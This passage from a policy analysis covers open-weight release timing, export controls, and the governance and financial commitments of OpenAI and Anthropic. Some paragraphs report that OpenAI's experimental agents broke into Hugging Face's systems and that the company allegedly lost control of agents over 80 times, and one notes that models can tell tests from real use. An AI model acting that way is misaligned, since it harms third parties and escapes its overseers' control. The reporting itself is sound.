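Commey assumes that adversaries find a substitute at a constant hazard rate of λ_S a year and defenders at λ_D. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Because the rates are constant, the average wait is 1/λ years. The illustrative values of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

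The advantage of attackers over defenders at time t is

Δ(t) = Δ₀ + q_S X_S(t) − (q_D + ηn) X_D(t).

Δ₀ is the advantage at the start. X_S and X_D change from 0 to 1 when adversaries and defenders get access, and q_S and q_D measure how much access helps them. The term ηn is the extra protection from having many different defenders, where n is their reach and η how productive they are. The total welfare from a policy is

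W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) {b − E[h(Δ(t))] − m} dt − I.

Here b is the yearly benefit from using the model, E[h(Δ)] is the expected harm from the attackers' advantage, m is the harm done by opportunistic attackers, and ρ is the discount rate for future years. I is a one-time expected loss from being unable to recall the weights. Safeguards reduce m but also make the model somewhat less useful to defenders. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards.

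If the laboratory withholds the model, each group can expect λ/[ρ(λ + ρ)] discounted years of access to a substitute. With ρ at 0.35, that is 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. Withholding therefore favors adversaries whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

By the same reasoning, publication most helps people who would otherwise lack the capability. At time t, it adds q × e^(−λt) to a group's expected capability. If the weights are equally useful to both groups, publication adds 0.39q for adversaries and 0.50q for defenders after one year. But if λ were 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, it would add about 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no substitutes in Commey's model, gain nearly the full q.

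With the illustrative values, the best policy is to give defenders the model first and publish it after 1.72 years, which has a welfare score of −1.067. Immediate publication with safeguards scores −1.112, restricted access −1.459 and publication with few restrictions −1.955. Commey warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed.

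Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, defenders first in 31.3%, restricted access in 18.3% and publication with few restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Restricted access, for example, was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

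In Commey's calculations, whether restricted access was best depended more on the amount of opportunistic misuse than on how fast adversaries found substitutes. Restricted access was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. Between the slowest and fastest rates for adversaries, that share fell only from 25.3% to 12.9%. This weakens the usual argument about rivals if only a capable state could steal or build the substitute. But if the rival publishes an open model, opportunistic attackers can download it too. Commey's calculations leave this out because they hold the harm from these attackers under restricted access at 4% of its level after unrestricted publication. They therefore make withholding look better than it would be in that case.

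The ranking also depends on the loss I, which Commey sets at 0.38 for publication with safeguards and 0 for restricted access. Raising 0.38 to about 0.73 would make restricted access better than immediate publication with safeguards under the welfare formula. Nobody has measured this loss, or how quickly real adversaries and defenders find substitutes. The UK institute's lag can't be used to estimate those rates, because a small hospital may be unable to run an open model that a criminal group already uses.

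An incident in July 2026 provides some direct evidence that defenders can need open weights. An OpenAI research model broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. When Hugging Face tried to analyze more than 17,000 records of the attack, commercial hosted models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the analysis by running GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own computers. The incident shows that hosted safeguards can block legitimate work, but not how often. Hugging Face's remedy of keeping a tested open model ready as a backup doesn't require every new model to be open.

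### How export law treats published models

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. New open-source exports would need a license, but the procedure would be simpler. The controls would cover deploying a restricted model on computers abroad, but not offering it to foreigners through a website or app.

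The draft thus treats publication as irreversible. The government can refuse permission before the upload, but a later ban would mainly burden Chinese companies, since foreigners would already have the files. Hosted access needs less control in advance because the company can still switch it off. A Chinese developer that uploaded its weights would end the government's chance to correct the decision as well as its own.

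An exemption of this kind could encourage companies to publish before the rules take effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until then, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, which should give officials some warning. The United States made a similar distinction in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but not exports of published weights. That May, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

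### What a company can learn before the upload

A company that wants to publish a model can first give it to selected outsiders, offer it as a hosted service, publish a smaller version, or wait.

Selected outsiders can look for faults and prepare defenses. Commey calculates the chance that a typical defender finishes before adversaries find a substitute and before publication. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ a year and the company publishes after τ years, the chance is

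μ/(μ + λ_S) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)].

With defender speed μ at 2.5 and adversary speed λ_S at 0.95, waiting three months gives a 42% chance of success and waiting a year gives 70%. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ_S = 4), waiting a year gives only 11%, and waiting longer hardly helps. The company should therefore ask recipients how long they need to install a fix before it decides how long to wait. The formula also leaves out the risk that a recipient leaks the model, as happened with LLaMA.

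By hosting a model before publishing its weights, a company can learn what ordinary users do with it and how they try to get around its safeguards, while it can still withdraw the model. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights. Meta gave itself at least nine weeks to learn from people's use of Muse Spark 1.2. The model was already on the market when Meta announced in August that it would publish the weights (Fortune, 2026).

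A trial can't show what people will do once they have removed a model's safeguards, so the company has to remove them itself and test the result. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Bengio and colleagues report that such tests have become harder to trust because models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

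A company that publishes a smaller model first, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer, can see how quickly outsiders remove the model's safeguards and what they build with it. The company learns little about abilities that only the larger model has, and it can't take back the smaller one.

OpenAI also postponed gpt-oss twice in the summer of 2025, the second time to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said one reason was that the weights could not be recalled once published. Waiting also lets a company see whether a rival publishes an equivalent model.

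The decision to publish model weights usually becomes irreversible before the public upload. Hosting companies that plan to sell access on launch day need the files beforehand. A developer can still ask a few partners under contract to delete them, but it has much less control over hundreds of outside testers. Once someone shares the weights anonymously, the developer can no longer reverse the decision, even if the official release date hasn't arrived.

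The company therefore has to work backward from the day the files first leave its control. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg has said Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. If partners need the files two weeks before launch, the board needs a week to decide, and a fine-tuning test takes three weeks, the test must begin at least six weeks before launch.

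## Changing the company's legal form and who controls it

A company can rewrite its charter if enough of the people with votes agree, so a change of legal form is never as final as publishing a model's weights. But a change usually gives somebody new rights or money, and undoing it then takes that person's consent or a court order. OpenAI has changed its form twice since it began as a nonprofit. It has also reversed the dismissal of its chief executive and dropped a plan to end nonprofit control.

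### OpenAI's first eight years

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Nobody owns a nonprofit, and OpenAI's charter dedicated its property irrevocably to its charitable purpose. The directors could have voted to close the organization or change its research plans, but they could not have divided its assets among themselves or sold them cheaply to investors, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California can take a charity's directors to court. This restriction on OpenAI's assets was the one part of the 2015 decision that the founders had made hard to reverse, and ten years later it gave both states a say in the company's restructuring.

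Donors gave OpenAI far less than the $1 billion its founders had announced, and training large models was becoming expensive. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could offer stakes to investors and employees. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Any returns above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the new arm.

For the first few months, OpenAI's board could have closed the for-profit arm by repaying a small group of investors. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. By then, most of OpenAI's staff worked for the for-profit arm, and many had a stake in its profits. The board still had the legal power to close it, but doing so would have ended the business that paid for the research.

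On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no vote, so only the board could formally reverse the dismissal. But within three days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, which was offering them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Many of these employees also hoped to sell shares in a planned deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. On the fifth day the board agreed to take Altman back.

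The board could still reverse Altman's firing because the staff had not yet left. If they had moved to Microsoft first, Altman would have returned to a company with almost no employees. Even so, the reversal had serious consequences for the people who had fired him. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), all but one of the original directors departed, and the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

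The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. In March 2024 the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The board therefore kept its legal power to dismiss a chief executive, but future directors who consider using it will know that the staff may leave.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would get shares and spend the proceeds on charitable work. OpenAI said it needed far more capital than it had expected and that investors wanted ordinary shares. Some investors had made part of their funding conditional on a restructuring.

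The nonprofit's directors could still drop the plan with a vote, and the two attorneys general could ask a court to block it. Musk had asked a federal judge to stop OpenAI's conversion, and charities and former employees urged the attorneys general to act. On May 5, 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Reversing course was fairly easy because the nonprofit had not yet given up control.

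Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations, and that many of its opponents' arguments failed when the facts were presented fairly. It did not concede that it had done anything unlawful.

The company also went ahead with much of the original plan. On October 28, 2025, it completed a recapitalization, replacing one set of ownership claims with another. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and investors' returns were no longer capped. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and Class N shares, which let it appoint the company's directors.

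Under the May announcement, the Foundation kept control of the company but not its claim to all profits above the caps. The Foundation can't recover that claim by replacing the company's directors. Somebody would have to buy out the investors or persuade a court to cancel their shares, and each new share sale adds owners who have paid for uncapped returns.

### What the agreement with California secures

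California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office investigated OpenAI's original and revised plans for a year and a half, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). It then agreed not to object in return for the conditions in its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the OpenAI Foundation. Delaware attached similar conditions, including advance notice of significant governance changes, to its own statement of no objection, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

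As long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to

- change its stated mission or its governance guidelines,
- sell itself or its material assets,
- issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create other shares that can vote on directors, or
- change its charter in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

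The Foundation's board can also remove the company's directors, but it is less clear whether anyone else can. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* summarizes Delaware's terms as giving the Foundation exclusive authority to appoint and remove directors, but the California agreement applies the word "sole" only to appointments. The company's charter is the place to check whether other shareholders could remove a director.

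On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the risk or release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

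The agreement also sets a timetable:

| When | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|
| At least 21 days before the Foundation consents | Notify the attorney general of a change of control, a new mission, a material cut in Class N rights or a headquarters move out of California |
| Before the change takes effect | Notify the attorney general of any material change to the safety committee's authority |
| Every quarter | Make senior company staff available to meet the attorney general's office |
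| Twice a year | Make members of the Foundation's mission committee available |
| Every year | Publish a report on progress toward the mission, and train directors who sit on both boards in their duties |
| By October 28, 2026 | Have at least one more Foundation director, besides Kolter, who is not on the company's board |

The 21-day notice gives the attorney general a short time to challenge a major change before it happens. The 21 days start only once OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, and the Foundation must pay reasonable costs for outside experts. But the attorney general has no automatic veto. To stop a change, the office would have to study it, find legal grounds and get a court order within 21 days unless OpenAI agreed to wait, and its review of the recapitalization took a year and a half.

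The agreement sets no fines and does not automatically undo anything if OpenAI breaks a promise. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The attorney general reserved all other legal rights and agreed not to object on the condition that the information OpenAI provided was accurate and complete. If OpenAI withheld something important, the state could argue that its consent no longer holds. A judge would still have to decide what to do about shares that investors had bought in the meantime.

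Some protections are easier to remove than others. The company cannot take away the Foundation's Class N shares, but the Foundation's board can give them up. The two sides can end or rewrite the agreement at any time, but only if both consent. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) expected that OpenAI might ask for changes if its structure made it hard to go public at a good price. A later attorney general could accept those changes without a public vote.

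### Accounts of the first year

When the recapitalization closed, OpenAI emphasized that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation was still in control and held a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. The company said the Foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against risks from AI.

The main critics doubt that the Foundation is acting independently of the company. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) and Orson Aguilar write on behalf of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups. They point out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the company's board. They also complain of undisclosed conflicts of interest, and have asked the federal securities regulator to pause OpenAI's share offering or attach conditions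 to it until the company discloses these risks.

If the Foundation sold its stake but kept control, investors would have a controller that lost nothing when the share price fell. The Foundation would have less reason to put profit first, but it would also give up its claim on the company's future growth, which it could recover only by buying shares at whatever they cost by then.

Since then California has sued both the Foundation and the company over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models took part over about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. It also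 says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the public that it ran such tests in secure environments under constant oversight, and the company says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

No court has ruled on these allegations. California brought the case under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which also apply to companies without a special agreement with the state. The safety committee's authority covers model development as well as release, so it could have demanded stronger containment. But its best-known power, halting a release, cannot prevent harm that a model causes while the company is still testing it.

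### Musk v. Altman

Musk also tried to reverse OpenAI's change of direction through the courts. He had given OpenAI roughly $40 million before he left its board in 2018. In February 2024 he sued in a California state court, then withdrew that case and filed a new one in federal court on August 5, 2024. He argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had persuaded him to support a charity and then used it to enrich themselves and others. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of helping them. OpenAI replied that Musk had himself supported a for-profit structure in 2017, had wanted to control it, and was now suing to slow down a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

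Musk first asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have stopped the conversion until a trial. To get one, a claimant normally has to show a good chance of winning and a risk of harm that a later judgment could not repair. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request but offered an early trial. OpenAI remained free to continue and had completed the recapitalization by the time a jury heard the case, so a victory for Musk would have raised the question of how to unwind it.

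In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for bringing his claims, and the court dismissed them. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken any promise to him, so its verdict is not a judgment on the company's change of form.

A legal deadline of this kind is called a limitation period. For some claims, the period starts when the wrong takes place. For others, such as fraud in California, it starts when the victim discovers the facts or knows enough that a reasonable person would have investigated, even if the victim did not.

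By August 5, 2021, three years before Musk filed his federal suit, OpenAI had been running its for-profit arm for more than two years, and Microsoft's first investment was public knowledge. In September 2020, after Microsoft got an exclusive license to GPT-3, Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft." He maintained that OpenAI's leaders had reassured him and that he understood what had happened only later.

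The effects of a change of legal form can take more than three years to appear. If a donor had known enough to sue in March 2019, when OpenAI announced the for-profit arm, a three-year limit on suing would have expired in March 2022. ChatGPT, which made the arm enormously valuable, came out eight months after that deadline, and OpenAI announced its plan to end nonprofit control nearly three years after it. A donor who sued in 2021 would have had trouble showing much harm, and by the time the harm was clear, the deadline would have passed.

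Limitation periods are justified because witnesses forget, and because investors and employees need to know at some point that nobody will cancel their shares. A donor or investor who is worried about a change but can't yet show any harm can ask the company for a tolling agreement, in which both sides agree to pause the limitation period. This preserves the option to sue at little cost, though the company may refuse. A new breach may start a new limitation period, but a later consequence of an old breach usually does not.

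One person's deadline to sue can pass while someone else still has time. Musk lost because he missed a three-year deadline, but California law gives the attorney general ten years to sue people who hold charitable property. The state's agreement with OpenAI also does not change either side's rights in other litigation.

### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic's founders set up the company as a public benefit corporation, so they never had to convert a charity. They then added a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Anthropic wanted directors to have reason to balance shareholders' interests against the public's when the company's decisions would have effects far beyond it. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. The number of directors they could elect was to grow gradually,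 according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, divides the company's shares into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, adding up to 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
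| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, one of whom needs extra approval, and the general vote elects the other three (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Before the offering, ordinary shareholders elected two directors and investors with preferred shares elected one (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The founders can now fill all three seats through their Class F share. According to the filing, buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

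The founders' new power became much harder to remove within a few days. Anthropic priced the shares on November 18 and expected to complete the sale on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). It planned to issue the Class F share immediately before completing the sale, and until then the board could still have changed the terms or called off the sale. Now an ordinary shareholder vote to abolish the Class F share would normally fail unless the founders supported it.

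The founders' control would not weaken if they sold their other shares. Each has promised to give away 80% of their stake, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of general votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Issuing more shares does not reduce that percentage either. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the ordinary shareholders decide. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their jointly owned company, which would require five to leave.

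The trust's share has no expiry date. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The board's nominating committee gets advance notice of appointments. A poor choice of trustee can therefore be corrected within a year, but only if the other trustees agree.

The people the trustees have chosen so far also affect how the trust is likely to use its power. Lichtenberg lists the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this group looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Such a trust might stop a financial abuse quickly but hesitate to challenge the company's engineers over a dangerous model.

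### Who can override Anthropic's trust

The rules for overriding the trust have changed over time. According to the forum post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier version of Anthropic's charter required the approval of at least 75% of the board, as well as a large shareholder vote, to change the provisions about the trust. On a board of five, 75% means four directors. Once the trust had chosen three directors, any such change would have needed support from at least two of them.

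But the trust also depends on a separate trust agreement, which was not public. Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026 that a supermajority of shareholders could dismiss the trustees, a power they call a "kill switch" and Anthropic calls a failsafe. In early October, loops found no such power in the charter then in force and inferred that the trust agreement must contain it. That charter required the trust's consent to convert its special share into an ordinary one.

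The October filing described a different balance of power. Mowshowitz reads it as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them, and as letting the trust run the company once enough founders have left. The earlier percentages may no longer apply, and the exact votes required are in the current trust agreement and the charter that took effect with the offering.

If employees' consent is decisive, their interests deserve as much attention as the trustees' qualifications. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that employees can defeat a board that has full legal authority. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote, which they can use without threatening to resign. Many joined because of the company's mission, so they might side with the trust in a dispute over safety. But most also own shares, so they would lose money if a trust decision sharply reduced the company's value.

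### The argument against guardians nobody can remove

Anthropic's trustees and the Foundation's directors are both mission guardians, people with the power to put a company's mission ahead of its investors' wishes. People usually worry that guardians will give in to investors and do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much, because nobody can replace them or tie their pay to how well they serve the mission. Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's.

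When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board of eleven, on which it filled only two seats. The other nine directors were independent. They chose their own colleagues and successors, and only a majority of them could have an independent director removed. They had primary responsibility for Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In 2008, the independent directors say, they persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont.

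In May 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's decided that sales in the West Bank conflicted with the integrity of the brand. In July the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. At least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell securities of Unilever, the company's owner, and the licensee sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by permanently transferring to the licensee the rights needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank. The independent directors went to court on July 5, after the transfer had closed. They won some payments in a settlement, but the sales continued.

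The directors had announced their decision about seventeen months before it would take effect, and Unilever used that time to make the opposite outcome almost irreversible. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and also defeated their own purpose. They see the same pattern in OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman.

The harm to investors is less certain than the harm to the mission. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value over a short period in July 2021, but it also published disappointing financial results at that time. A news story that Fried and Reiter cite attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. Fried discloses that he has testified as an expert in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts the paper covers.

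It is also debatable whether these guardians failed because they were too hard to remove. Their legal positions were secure, but they did not control what they needed to carry out their decisions. At Ben & Jerry's, Unilever controlled the business and could get around the directors. At OpenAI, the staff could have taken the business elsewhere. One could just as well conclude that guardians need more power, or that they should find out who can defeat a decision before announcing it.

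### The argument for entrenching them

The best reason to protect guardians from removal is that the threat of it can influence them even if investors never dismiss anyone. Suppose investors would remove Anthropic's trustees over any decision that cost investors more than $20 billion. Trustees who knew this would probably intervene only when the cost was lower. But the decisions for which a company most needs a guardian, such as withholding a dangerous and very profitable model, are likely to cost more. Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch would substantially reduce guardians' ability to protect society, and that governments have limited ability to regulate AI as fast as it changes.

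They reply that guardians at one or two companies would achieve little, because competitors would take any business those companies gave up. Companies use the same argument to justify publishing model weights, and it is just as weak here if no competitor has an equally dangerous model yet.

Entrenchment also makes a company's promises more credible. A charity, government or employee who relies on Anthropic's stated mission has more reason to believe in it if next year's shareholders can't vote to abolish the trust. But entrenchment also makes a bad guardian as hard to remove as a good one. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) makes a similar point about the founders' votes, which could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns but also concentrate authority in a small group.

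Fried and Reiter found only three companies of this type (Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic), which is too few to settle the question. They left out companies such as Patagonia and Bosch, which have mission-based owners but no outside investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling trust or foundation has goals close to those of investors. Only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had guardians whom investors could not remove, and both had a public breakdown. If half of all such companies eventually broke down, there would still be a one-in-four chance that both of these would.

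The time before each breakdown gives another rough measure. Ben & Jerry's went about 21 years and OpenAI's for-profit arm nearly five, for a total of two breakdowns in about 26 years, or around 8% a year. With so few cases, a standard statistical calculation gives a range of about 1% to 28% a year. The true figure for AI companies could fall outside that range, because their guardians have to make more consequential decisions than those at Ben & Jerry's.

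The strongest formal protection also did not keep the Ben & Jerry's directors on the board for long once the owner changed. Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, whose shares began trading on December 8, 2025. A week later, according to a Reuters report that Fried and Reiter cite, Ben & Jerry's ousted the chair of the independent board and set new term limits. Most of the other independent directors also left.

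## Taking on obligations to investors and suppliers

A board with full legal power to stop a project may still be unable to afford to stop it. By November 2026 Anthropic had taken on $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It must pay much of this even if it decides to train fewer models.

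Financial commitments limit a company's later choices in four main ways. Investors may promise funds only if the company does something by a deadline. Suppliers may require minimum payments for computing whether or not the company uses it, and the company then needs enough revenue to make those payments. If the company also sells shares to the public, it takes on duties to people who paid a market price in the hope of growth.

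| Obligation | What would release the company | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Funding with a deadline | Meeting the condition, repaying the money or getting a waiver | The investor, for a waiver |
| Minimum payments | Expiry, the supplier's breach, a termination fee, resale or renegotiation | The supplier, unless the contract already gives a way out |
| Revenue to cover the payments | Cash reserves, lower costs or new funding | Lenders or investors, for new funding |
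| Duties to public shareholders | Buying out the public's shares | The board and, usually, a majority of shareholders |

Insolvency can end all four obligations. In a US bankruptcy, a company can reject a contract if the judge approves, and the supplier then joins the other creditors claiming compensation. But shareholders usually lose almost everything, so few boards would choose bankruptcy to escape these obligations.

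### Funding with a deadline

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. According to press reports, the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change its legal form within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead another round of up to $40 billion, but the total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by December 31.

Abandoning the restructuring could therefore have cost OpenAI $20 billion in new investment and $6.6 billion in repayments. This helps explain why OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep nonprofit control but still removed the caps on investors' returns. It finished the restructuring about nine weeks before the deadline, and SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December.

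A funding deadline also helps anyone else whose consent the company needs, as OpenAI needed Microsoft's. In the agreement they announced on the day of the recapitalization, Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the company and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it step in before OpenAI rented computing from anyone else.

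Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again in April 2026. They made Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive, allowed OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud company, and capped the total revenue share that OpenAI pays Microsoft.

Anthropic's conditional funding depends on growth, not on a change in legal form. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can request up to $20 billion from Google until December 2030, though Google can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones. A long pause in development could therefore cut off outside funding just as it reduced revenue.

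### Which of OpenAI's promises are binding

In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That total included signed contracts as well as plans that OpenAI or its partners could still drop.

| Announcement | Size | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate data centers, January 2025 | $500 billion over four years | Investment plan |
| Oracle, 2025 | About $300 billion over five years | Contract, according to press reports |
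| Nvidia, September 2025 | Up to $100 billion invested in OpenAI | Letter of intent |
| Broadcom, October 2025 | Chips using 10 gigawatts of power | Term sheet, a preliminary outline |
| Microsoft, October 2025 | $250 billion | Contract |
| Amazon, November 2025 | $38 billion over seven years | Contract |

The contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon total $588 billion, well under half of Altman's figure. OpenAI might owe a different amount if it stopped buying, but the companies have not published the full termination terms.

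The Nvidia plan changed within five months. In February 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead, as part of a larger funding round. That month OpenAI was also telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing spending by 2030. That figure covers fewer years than the $1.4 trillion, so not all of the difference is a cut. OpenAI was still adding obligations. It expanded its Amazon contract by $100 billion over eight years, while Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, though $35 billion of that depended on certain conditions.

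OpenAI can still reverse its plan to go public. *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026) reported that the company filed a confidential draft in June, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reported in late October that the share sale was expected next year. Anthropic (2026) said the draft it submitted on June 1 gave it "the option to go public," and a draft does little more than that. US rules require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. When OpenAI publishes its filing, outsiders should learn much more about its largest contracts.

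### What Anthropic has to pay

Anthropic's first public filing, on October 26, left the total of its commitments blank, so others estimated it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $475 billion for cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. The figure in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) falls between those two, and Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic then published its own total of $895.4 billion on November 2 and raised it to $900.9 billion on November 10. It expects to incur about half of this, $451.6 billion, before the end of 2030.

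The share of the total that is binding depends on the contract. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the terms for the first three suppliers below, and Zinner gives the terms for SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
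| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After Microsoft's breach, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. The three minimums total $276.2 billion, or 31% of all its commitments.

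The $120.5 billion figure for SpaceXAI is a maximum. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, probably in December 2026. If it gave notice as early as possible, both agreements would end by about June 2027, and it would pay at most $22 billion from December on. Kahn's figure of $389.9 billion for Anthropic's four largest cloud suppliers includes the full $120.5 billion, so it considerably overstates what Anthropic must pay. But Anthropic can leave these agreements easily only because SpaceXAI, which trains competing models, can cancel on the same notice.

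The other $500 billion or so includes chip leases and contracts with smaller cloud companies. How much of this Anthropic could cancel depends on the terms of each contract. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for further computing on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031. It leaves this out of the total because the amount depends on delivery and prices.

Breaking one of these contracts could put Anthropic's others at risk. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults under other agreements. Lenders could then demand early repayment, and Anthropic could lose access to computing.

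### Customers who can leave

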